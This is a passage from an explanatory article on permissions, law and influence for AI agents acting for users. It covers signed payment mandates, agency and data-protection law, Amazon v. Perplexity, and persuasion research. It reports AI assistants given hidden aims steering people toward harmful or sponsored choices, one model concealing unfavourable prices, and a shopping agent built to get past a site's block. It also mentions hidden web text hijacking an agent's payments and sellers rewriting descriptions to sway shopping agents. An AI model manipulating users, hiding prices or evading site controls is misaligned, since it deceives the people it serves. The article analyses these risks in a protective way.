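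South and colleagues therefore want exact rules about what an agent may access, and treat plain-language descriptions of the task as guidance only. In their example, a user says the agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this instruction into a list of folders, which the user corrects and approves. They warn that the user may miss a subtle mistake, that the list can go out of date as the work changes, and that outside services may not enforce it. They present a design with worked examples and leave testing the translation from instructions to rules for future work.

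### Signed payment mandates

Payments are the easiest part of Ana's request to specify exactly, because a payment always has an amount and a recipient. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent presents two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items. The payment mandate shows the wallet company, and where relevant the card network, that the agent may pay for them.

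What Ana signs depends on whether she is there:

| | Ana is present | Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees and signs | The finished checkout, such as a $25 deposit to Harbor Dental | Limits, such as one dental deposit of up to $40 this week |
| Who signs the final purchase | Ana | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant and wallet company check | That the purchase is the one she signed | That the purchase falls within the limits she signed |

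In both cases the approval screen has to run on ordinary software, without a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. When Ana signs limits in advance, the mandate names her agent's key, so a thief couldn't use the mandate with another agent. AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. The agent should also show each company only the limits that company needs to check. If her ceiling is in the payment mandate, the wallet company can enforce it without the dentist learning that she would have paid $40.

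To prevent an agent from using one set of limits for several purchases, the specification also bars it from presenting the limits again unless the first attempt was rejected. But this rule works only if the agent obeys it, and the protocol is otherwise designed not to rely on the agent, so in practice the wallet company would have to keep track of how many times the limits had been used.

A signature proves who approved a request, but the request can still be vague. A sample mandate from an earlier version of AP2 contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", with the merchant and product fields left empty. An agent could satisfy it with almost any red shoes. The newer version has limits that software can check, but whoever introduces a new kind of limit must also supply a method for evaluating it. "Up to $40" is easy to evaluate, but for "a dentist" someone would have to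 decide which businesses count, perhaps from a register of licensed practices.

Visa and Mastercard have their own programs, Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay, which let an agent pay with a token in place of the card number. AP2 is meant to work with different payment methods and gives card networks a role in checking the mandates.

Mandates also serve as evidence of consent. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 works with, companies are expected to store mandates and perhaps verify them months later. If Ana approved the finished checkout, the record would show what she saw and signed. If she signed only limits, it would show that she authorized some dental deposit, which may not settle a complaint that the agent chose a dentist two hours away. AP2 leaves others to handle such disputes. It also lets companies accept a signature because they trust the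 agent's provider, without a credential of Ana's own, in which case the evidence is only as reliable as the provider's records.

### Turning a vague request into exact limits

The table applies four of these proposals to three things that could go wrong, assuming the services support the proposals and Ana has approved the access her task needs.

| | The agent writes to her manager | The agent pays $40 to a stranger | The dentist wants $50 |
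|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | Ana gets a prompt | Ana gets a prompt | Ana gets a prompt |
| MiniScope | Goes out | Goes through | Goes through |
| AC4A | Refused, if permissions can name recipients | Refused, if they can name payees | Refused, if they can cap amounts |
| AP2, limits signed in advance | Not covered | Refused only if the limits exclude the stranger | Refused |

How specific a permission can be depends on when Ana grants it. She can't name the dentist in advance, so limits she signs at the start have to describe the payee in general terms. Once the agent has found a dentist, every proposal except MiniScope could restrict the payment to that practice. A sensible product would let the agent search within loose limits, then have Ana approve the exact payee and amount with a Roesner-style button at the end.

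A request like "find me a dentist" still has to be turned into limits. In PAuth, a language model at each service does this, and in South's proposal and AP2, the agent or another model does. Ana doesn't always see the result. PAuth shows her the task but not the slices, so she approves her own words without seeing how her bank or mail company has interpreted them. MiniScope shows her the provider's description of a scope. South and colleagues would show her the rules themselves, which is more transparent, but she would have to check them for errors. On Dougherty's account of consent, her own words are good evidence of what she meant, but a rule she has never seen only shows how a model interpreted them.

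The task may then change, for example if the only free slot is the week after next. PAuth would need a new signed task or an answer to a prompt. MiniScope would recalculate but keep every scope already granted, so its permissions grow within a session much as OAuth's do. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents should plan further ahead and submit more complete tasks to reduce the number of approvals. But a longer plan contains more guesses about things nobody knows yet, such as which dentists will reply.

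Michael and Roesner checked 21 research systems for three qualities: low user effort, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Twelve systems reduced effort, 11 had formal rules and 12 had predictable enforcement, but none had all three. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also had predictable enforcement and two others had formal rules. AC4A was among the closest to having all three, but it doesn't fully formalize its permissions, and it relies on outside companies to write checks that might use AI.

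Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable. PAuth, which was not among the 21 systems, arguably comes nearer, because ordinary software compiles and enforces its rules and the user only has to write a request. But those rules depend on a translation made by a model, and the user has to put much of the saved effort into wording the request exactly. Michael and Roesner also found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and that MiniScope allows this only between sessions. If Ana changed her mind while the agent was writing to dentists, she might have to end the conversation before she could change or withdraw its permission.

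Adoption is another obstacle. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized. MiniScope could be added without the services' help because it uses the scopes they already publish, but it is the least exact of these proposals. PAuth needs either every service to run a language model and verify signatures, or a trusted intermediary to hold Ana's OAuth tokens and do the checking. With an intermediary, her mail company would still see an ordinary token that allows sending any message to anyone, and Ana would have to trust one more company with her mailbox.

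Wallet companies and merchants have a direct reason to support exact permissions, because one of them loses money when a payment is disputed. A mail company loses little when an agent uses a valid token to send an unwanted message. Ana may therefore be able to limit her agent to one $25 payment well before she can limit it to emailing dentists.

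## What has the user authorized in law, and whose permission is also needed?

Until exact permissions are common, Ana's agent may pay a dentist more than she allowed or tell her manager where she will be on Thursday. Contract and payment law determine whether she is bound by what the agent did. Data-protection law determines whether the company behind the agent could lawfully use her mail to do it. The agent may also need permission that Ana cannot give, from a shop, a friend, or a stranger who receives one of its messages.

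### A deposit above the limit

Suppose the agent books a visit at Harbor Dental and agrees to a $60 deposit, although Ana set a limit of $40. If she had sent a human assistant, agency law would determine whether she owed the clinic the money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law on the subject, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal has to honor a deal if the agent had authority to make it, and authority comes in two main kinds:

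- **Actual authority** depends on what passed between principal and agent. The assistant has it if he reasonably believes, from what Ana told him, that she wants him to make this deal.
- **Apparent authority** depends on what the other side reasonably believes, provided that the belief comes from something the principal said or did.

The assistant knew about the $40 limit, so he had no actual authority to agree to $60. He might still have had apparent authority if Ana had told the clinic that he handled her bookings. It wouldn't be enough for him to tell the clinic that himself. If Ana had to pay, she could recover her loss from him, because an agent who exceeds his actual authority is liable to his principal.

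According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can't be an agent or a principal. It is an instrument of its user, even when it malfunctions in a way she didn't expect. On this view, Ana's AI agent, like her phone, can't have legal authority.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, takes the same approach. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but treats it as a tool, not an agent in the legal sense. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of their actions or read the terms. According to the official comments, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. If programs one day act autonomously, the comments leave courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

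Section 14 prevents Ana from arguing that there is no contract because no human on her side agreed to it, but it doesn't determine whether the $60 booking was her act. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, which the other side can prove in any way, and the effect of that attribution depends on the circumstances. A court could treat the agent as a tool Ana used and hold her responsible for what it did. Or it could apply the rules on authority by analogy, since an agent interprets instructions much as a human assistant does, and ask what the clinic had reason to believe about the agent's authority.

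Ana probably loses on either approach if the clinic saw only an ordinary booking in her name. The approaches differ when the other side has reason to suspect a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. Because a program doesn't know anything, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote it. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because its developers knew nothing about Harbor Dental when they built it.

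The payment system partly determines what the clinic knows. Under AP2's recommendations, only the wallet company would see Ana's spending limit, so the clinic would have no reason to doubt a $60 booking. The wallet company would refuse the payment, but Ana might still owe the clinic for the appointment.

The Act lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. The typical case is a shopper who types 100 when she means 10. In Ana's case, her own agent made the mistake, and the provision doesn't clearly cover that.

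She could also try to recover the extra $20 from the agent's company. Unlike the software, the company is a legal person, so she could argue that it had agreed to act for her and owed her an agent's duties. The company would reply that it only supplied a tool, and would point to its terms of service. In Europe, as Jenkins and colleagues note, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not an overpaid deposit.

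### Who bears the loss from a payment

The rules on payments are more definite, and they are unfavorable to people who share access. In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from bank accounts, including those made by debit card. It protects consumers from unauthorized transfers, meaning those that someone else starts without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer. If a thief uses Ana's debit card and she tells the bank within two business days of learning the card is gone, she loses at most $50.

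However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given her card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who takes out more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

Whether an AI agent counts as a person may not matter for this rule. If the agent's company is the person who received access, the exclusion applies. If the agent is only a tool, Ana made the transfer herself. Either way, the bank can refuse to refund a payment that exceeded her limit. To protect herself from the next one, she has to notify the bank, because switching the agent to "Always ask" or telling it to stop doesn't count as notice.

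Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. The regulation also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

| What happens | Paid from a bank account | Paid by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the dentist $60 against a $40 limit | Probably Ana's loss | Probably Ana's loss, unless she can dispute the charge on other grounds |
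| The agent pays again after Ana has told the bank or card company to stop its payments | Probably the bank's loss | Probably the card company's loss |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a stranger | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A thief uses the card number without involving the agent | At most $50 if she reports it promptly | At most $50 |

The hidden-text case is unsettled. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. Ana could argue that the attacker in effect took control of her access. The bank could argue that she gave that access to the agent, and that the agent made the payment. Ana's argument seems better, since she never gave the attacker any authority, but the regulation wasn't written for software that strangers can manipulate.

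### When data-protection consent is valid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK retains in a similar form, requires a company to have at least one of six legal bases for using personal data. One of these is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed by a clear act. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

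Clicking "Allow always" is a clear act, but it is hardly specific. The GDPR requires consent to relate to stated purposes, and a request to "use your email to help you" barely states one. The GDPR is also stricter than Dougherty's account of consent, under which an ambiguous click still permits whatever the evidence supports. It does not accept ambiguous or uninformed consent as a legal basis, and it requires the company to prove that the user consented.

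Withdrawal raises a more practical problem, because Ana can connect her mail in a minute, but after disconnecting it she has to delete the saved copies of her messages separately. The company could argue that disconnecting is the withdrawal and that it keeps the copies on another legal basis, but then it should have told her so. Withdrawal applies only to the future, so it doesn't make the agent's earlier reading of her mail unlawful.

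A company often doesn't need consent, because it can also use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person. If Ana asks an agent to book a restaurant, the company has to read her calendar, and it doesn't need separate GDPR consent to do so. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this contract basis narrowly in a 2023 case involving Meta, requiring the use to be objectively indispensable to the service. Personalized advertising on a social network didn't qualify. An agent's company could argue that almost anything in a mailbox might be indispensable to a general assistant, but that argument is too broad, because it would leave the contract basis with no limit.

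Booking a dentist is different from booking a restaurant because it involves health. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics and a few other subjects, and necessity for a contract is not enough to use it. The company usually needs explicit consent. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that an online order for pharmacy medicines reveals health data even if the medicines need no prescription, so a dental appointment very probably does too. The legal basis may thus change in the middle of a task:

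| What the company does with Ana's mail | Likely legal basis | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a restaurant confirmation | Contract | It reads far more mail than it needs |
| Finds a dentist or reads a biopsy result | Explicit consent | The consent screen mentioned email but not health |
| Reads a friend's plans for dinner | Legitimate interests, which the company has to weigh against the friend's | The friend doesn't know and can't object |
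| Uses her mail to improve its models | Consent, or arguably legitimate interests | She connected her mail for a different purpose |

Google's or Microsoft's consent screen records that Ana gave the agent's company access to her mailbox, but each company still has to justify its own use of what it finds there.

### What regulators have said about agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published an early assessment of agents in January 2026. It said that organizations remain responsible for the personal data their agents use. It listed the risk that companies would define their purposes for using data too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks, which is the weakness of "Allow always" described above. It also warned that personal assistants would concentrate a lot of information about someone in one place.

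In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance telling businesses that they are responsible for the conduct of the agents they use to deal with customers, as they would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. This helps Ana if the clinic's booking agent misleads her, but much less if her own agent causes the harm. The company that sold her the agent does, however, also have to obey consumer law in dealing with her.

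EU bodies have mostly applied existing rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, listed agentic AI among the technologies to watch in its TechSonar report for 2025–2026. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned people against running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on systems that hold sensitive data. According to Jenkins and colleagues, existing rules are difficult to rely on because the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and the product-liability rules each assign duties to particular roles, such as a provider or a controller, but one agent may combine a model, plug-ins and memory from several companies. A person supervising the agent may see only the final output, while another company holds the log of the step that went wrong.

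Such logs would also be the best evidence of what Ana authorized, but they would contain her messages and other people's. This is why the workshop's experts described traceability as a paradox. They suggest keeping routine data for less time than evidence of incidents, and showing each reviewer only what they are entitled to see.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its general test for deception is whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to them. A button marked "Needs approval" that lets some actions through could fail this test, and so could an "Allow Always" option that covers more than most people think. The company would then be liable for the misleading label whether or not the customer's click was valid consent. The FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational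 AI to small businesses, in August 2025, but over sales claims rather than permissions, alleging that what the company said about earnings and refunds had cost some customers as much as $250,000.

### When the service objects: Amazon v. Perplexity

Ana can let her agent into her Amazon account, but Amazon also has rules about who may use its site. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity it didn't allow this. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within a day Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity also declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

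Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both laws prohibit accessing a computer without authorization, and the companies disagreed about whose authorization counted. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon said that an agent has to identify itself and accept the site's decision about whether to allow it.

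On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continued. The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and its users had given it access to their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She later suspended the order on the Ninth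 Circuit's instructions.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, set out the reasoning:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
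3. Comet runs on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity doesn't.

The California law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who causes the access, so the claim under it failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

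The court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's site, so it didn't have to decide whose authorization was needed. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission outweighs a site's objection. The court also limited its decision to this law and this product, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

That leaves agents such as Muse and dots in a weaker position than Comet, because they run on computers that belong to Meta and OpenAI. When one of them opens a shop's website, the company's machine makes the request. Ropes & Gray expects that this design could lead to a different result, in which case *Power Ventures* would be the closer precedent. However, in comments following McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling with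 a case about a video recorder that a cable company ran on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. A court could similarly hold that a user who sends Muse to a shop makes the request, although she does less herself and may not be watching when Muse reaches the site.

If the user is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision, a person who has access doesn't violate the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy alone can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that requires a technical barrier. An Amazon customer who only ignores the terms of service is therefore fairly safe from hacking claims, though Amazon could close her account.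 Her protection is less certain if she helps an agent get around a block.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on the facts then before the court. The case is back in the district court, and neither ruling so far was a final judgment.

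A contract claim can succeed even when a CFAA claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles didn't violate the CFAA, but hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Amazon also began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Customers saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokeswoman compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

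The comparison is somewhat persuasive. Ana's mail company already decides which programs may connect through OAuth, and few people think her consent alone should let any program in. An agent that connects through OAuth has permission from both Ana and the company, while one that signs in with her password has only hers. But Amazon sells its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent doesn't look at, so it has reasons unrelated to customers' safety to refuse rival agents. A restaurant that turns away a delivery app also doesn't usually control which other restaurants people can find.

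The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose would let a site admit some agents without admitting all automated traffic. Many sites can currently only ban a whole class of programs by name. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so agent companies have little reason to adopt the tokens unless sites promise something in return.

### People whose messages the agent reads

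Ana's friends have no contract with the company that runs her agent, and most don't know the company exists. The GDPR doesn't apply to Ana's personal correspondence, but it covers companies that provide the means of handling it. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using her friends' data as well as hers.

European regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. When someone connects a budgeting app to her bank account, the app also sees the names of people who have paid her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, called these people "silent parties" in guidelines from 2020. It said that the app may use their data to serve its customer, on the basis of legitimate interests and within what the silent parties would reasonably expect, but generally may not reuse it for other purposes. By analogy, an agent may read a friend's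 message to find the date of a dinner, but the company that runs the agent may not build a profile of the friend.

A mailbox raises a harder legal problem than a bank statement because people write about their illnesses, faith and politics. Legitimate interests aren't enough for this kind of data, and only the friend could give explicit consent. On a strict reading, hardly any ordinary mailbox in Europe could lawfully be opened to an agent. A company could argue that it only processes the mail on Ana's behalf, as a mail provider does. This is plausible while the agent files and searches, but less so once the company decides for itself what the agent should remember.

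US law is more permissive. Federal wiretap law generally requires only one party to a conversation to consent, so Ana's consent is usually enough. But California requires everyone's consent before an outsider reads or records a message in transit. In 2013, a federal judge there refused to dismiss claims that Google had scanned emails that people without Gmail sent to Gmail users. The judge rejected the argument that these senders had consented by writing to a Gmail address.

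Courts disagree about when software counts as an outsider. Some treat it as an extension of the person using it, like a tape recorder. Others ask whether its maker could use the conversations for its own purposes. A federal judge applied this second test in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned an AI service that listened to calls between companies and their customers, and let the case proceed. Under this test, an agent is more likely to count as an outsider if its company is allowed to train on conversations. The California rule probably doesn't cover mail that has already arrived, since it is no longer in transit, but it may cover a live chat or phone call that the agent conducts.

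### People who don't know they are dealing with an agent

Usman, who drove to Matt Robb's house to buy a keyboard, thought that Robb had written Muse's messages. His mistake doesn't necessarily undo the sale. Ontario, where Robb lives, has a statute like the US one, under which an electronic agent and a human can form a contract. Usman might therefore have been entitled to the keyboard at the agreed price, even though Robb had never heard of him. To claim compensation for the journey, he would have to rely on the false statement that Robb was at home.

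Some laws require that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people to inform them of this, unless it is obvious. The duty falls on the provider, so Ana can't waive it for the dentist's receptionist. California's narrower bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote, and it requires an intent to mislead. A seller like Robb, who didn't know what his agent was writing, would have had no such intent.

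Neither law clearly covers an email that an agent writes in its user's name. If Ana reads the draft and presses "Send", the message is hers, and the receptionist is dealing with Ana. If the agent writes, sends and answers the replies overnight, the receptionist is in practice interacting with an AI system, and the better reading of the AI Act is that she should be told so.

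## How far do agents shape what people choose?

Behavioral influence is an agent's effect on what its user, or someone it deals with for the user, believes, wants or chooses. If the receptionist has been told that she is dealing with an AI, the agent can still talk her into a lower deposit. It can also affect the decisions of its user, Ana, with only the access that her task needs.

Suppose 12 dental practices near Ana have a free slot next week, and her agent shows her three. It could make 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered lists from the same calendar and emails. It also writes the reasons, such as "excellent reviews" for one dentist and "some patients mention long waits" for another, and it may add a button that books the top one. Ana asked for all of this, so none of it is overreach. Even a task-fitted permission would normally allow any of the 1,320 lists.

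When the agent lists and describes dentists for Ana, it influences her. If she told it to book whichever seems best, it chooses for her, so what influences the agent matters too. When it writes to the receptionist to ask for an earlier slot, it influences someone else on her behalf.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a market with three products, where an AI either advises the consumer or chooses for her. An assistant recommends the two products that suit her best and lets her compare them. An agent picks one, and she buys it if it leaves her no worse off. In this model, both rank products purely by their value to the consumer.

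Ana's approval is a weak safeguard if her agent also considers the commission its company would earn. Suppose Harbor Dental would be worth $60 to Ana after fees, while a rival would be worth $45 to her but would pay the agent's company $20 per booking. An agent that added the two amounts would suggest the rival, because its total is $65 and Harbor Dental's is $60. Ana would approve, because the rival is still better than no dentist, and she would lose $15 without knowing it.

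### Persuasion in conversation

The largest trials of AI persuasion are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, shifted opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations shifted opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message did. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, but the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

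Personalization added little to the models' persuasiveness. Giving them a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details, raised the effect by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A 2025 debate trial led by Francesco Salvi found a clearer benefit. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had facts such as the other person's age and politics. A mailbox contains far more information than either trial supplied, perhaps including what Ana told a friend about her fear of needles. We therefore can't infer from the small effect of a short profile what an agent could do with years of mail, but that result is a reason not to assume that more data makes an AI much more persuasive.

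Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against people in 18,978 conversations. AI shifted political opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote, since it averaged 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54 and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to suspect the AI or person of lying.

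Earlier research found less difference between AI and people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials and a later one of eight studies, both of which found AI about as persuasive as people. These analyses probably covered weaker models on the whole.

An agent's message on Ana's phone may be only two lines long, too short for 37 claims. Its effect on her choice of dentist probably depends more on which dentists it mentions and how it describes them.

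### Hidden incentives and sponsored recommendations

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that tried to help them, and others had one that secretly tried to promote a harmful option.

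In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it was simply helpful. For purchases, the figures were about 61% and 28%, though the paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful assistant. Also giving the assistant with a hidden aim a list of psychological tactics made no significant difference to these rates. Most people considered the assistants with hidden aims helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only the hidden aim, and 29% did when it also had the tactics. More may have noticed, since nobody asked them directly.

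In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. Participants believed the choice was real. The researchers had internally marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and the table compares five ways of promoting them. The last column shows how accurately participants named the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

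| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

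Putting sponsored books first in a chat had only a small effect on what people chose, not significantly different from putting them first in a search engine. When the models were instructed to persuade, people chose sponsored books at nearly three times the search engine's rate, and the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce this. All five models in the experiment behaved similarly.

The models promoted sponsored books partly by adding caveats to the descriptions of other books or keeping those descriptions short and flat. Descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added more caveats about the rest, but this is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control how many caveats the model used. Still, "some patients mention long waits" is this kind of caveat, and Ana would have trouble telling whether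 it was honest advice.

The researchers also looked for signs of regret by letting participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences among the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But they picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, whereas an advertiser might pay most to promote something people wouldn't otherwise choose. Someone who keeps her book also can't compare it with one the chatbot dismissed in half a sentence.

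Models may recommend a sponsored option even when it costs far more. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes a test in which 23 models acted as travel assistants with instructions to favor sponsors. Sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternatives cost $500 to $699. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. According to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), one model also concealed prices in 24% of cases where the comparison was unfavorable.

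View from the Wing objects that the test only shows models following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. Both points are fair, and the test isn't evidence that any company steers its users this way. But Ana doesn't see the company's instructions to her agent. If those instructions favored certain dentists, a model that reliably followed them would be a problem for her.

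An agent can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with a simulated shopping agent and no human participants. If Ana's agent asks how soon she wants to be seen but not what she wants to pay, it will probably suggest a different dentist than if it had asked both.

### What sways an agent that chooses for its user

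Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store that showed agents eight products per page. They told each agent to find a good product for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings. They then fitted the choices to a standard formula, in which the probability of picking product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), summed over all eight products k.

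Uⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's features. If a feature adds β to the score, it multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which raises a 10% chance of purchase to about 24%. The table shows the effects of other changes, also starting from 10%.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
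| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position had little effect on the people who chose books in a chat, but it had a large effect on two of these three agents. The "Sponsored" label made all three slightly less likely to buy, so letting an agent choose might protect a user from some openly labeled advertising. But a shop can sell sponsored placement in the top row, and for every model, the top row increased the likelihood of a purchase more than the label reduced it.

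When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 also failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Telling agents to ignore a product's position on the page didn't remove its effect on their choices. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, so an agent's choices can change even when neither the user nor the shops change anything.

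Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent. The rewrites raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent, although three quarters of them had no significant effect.

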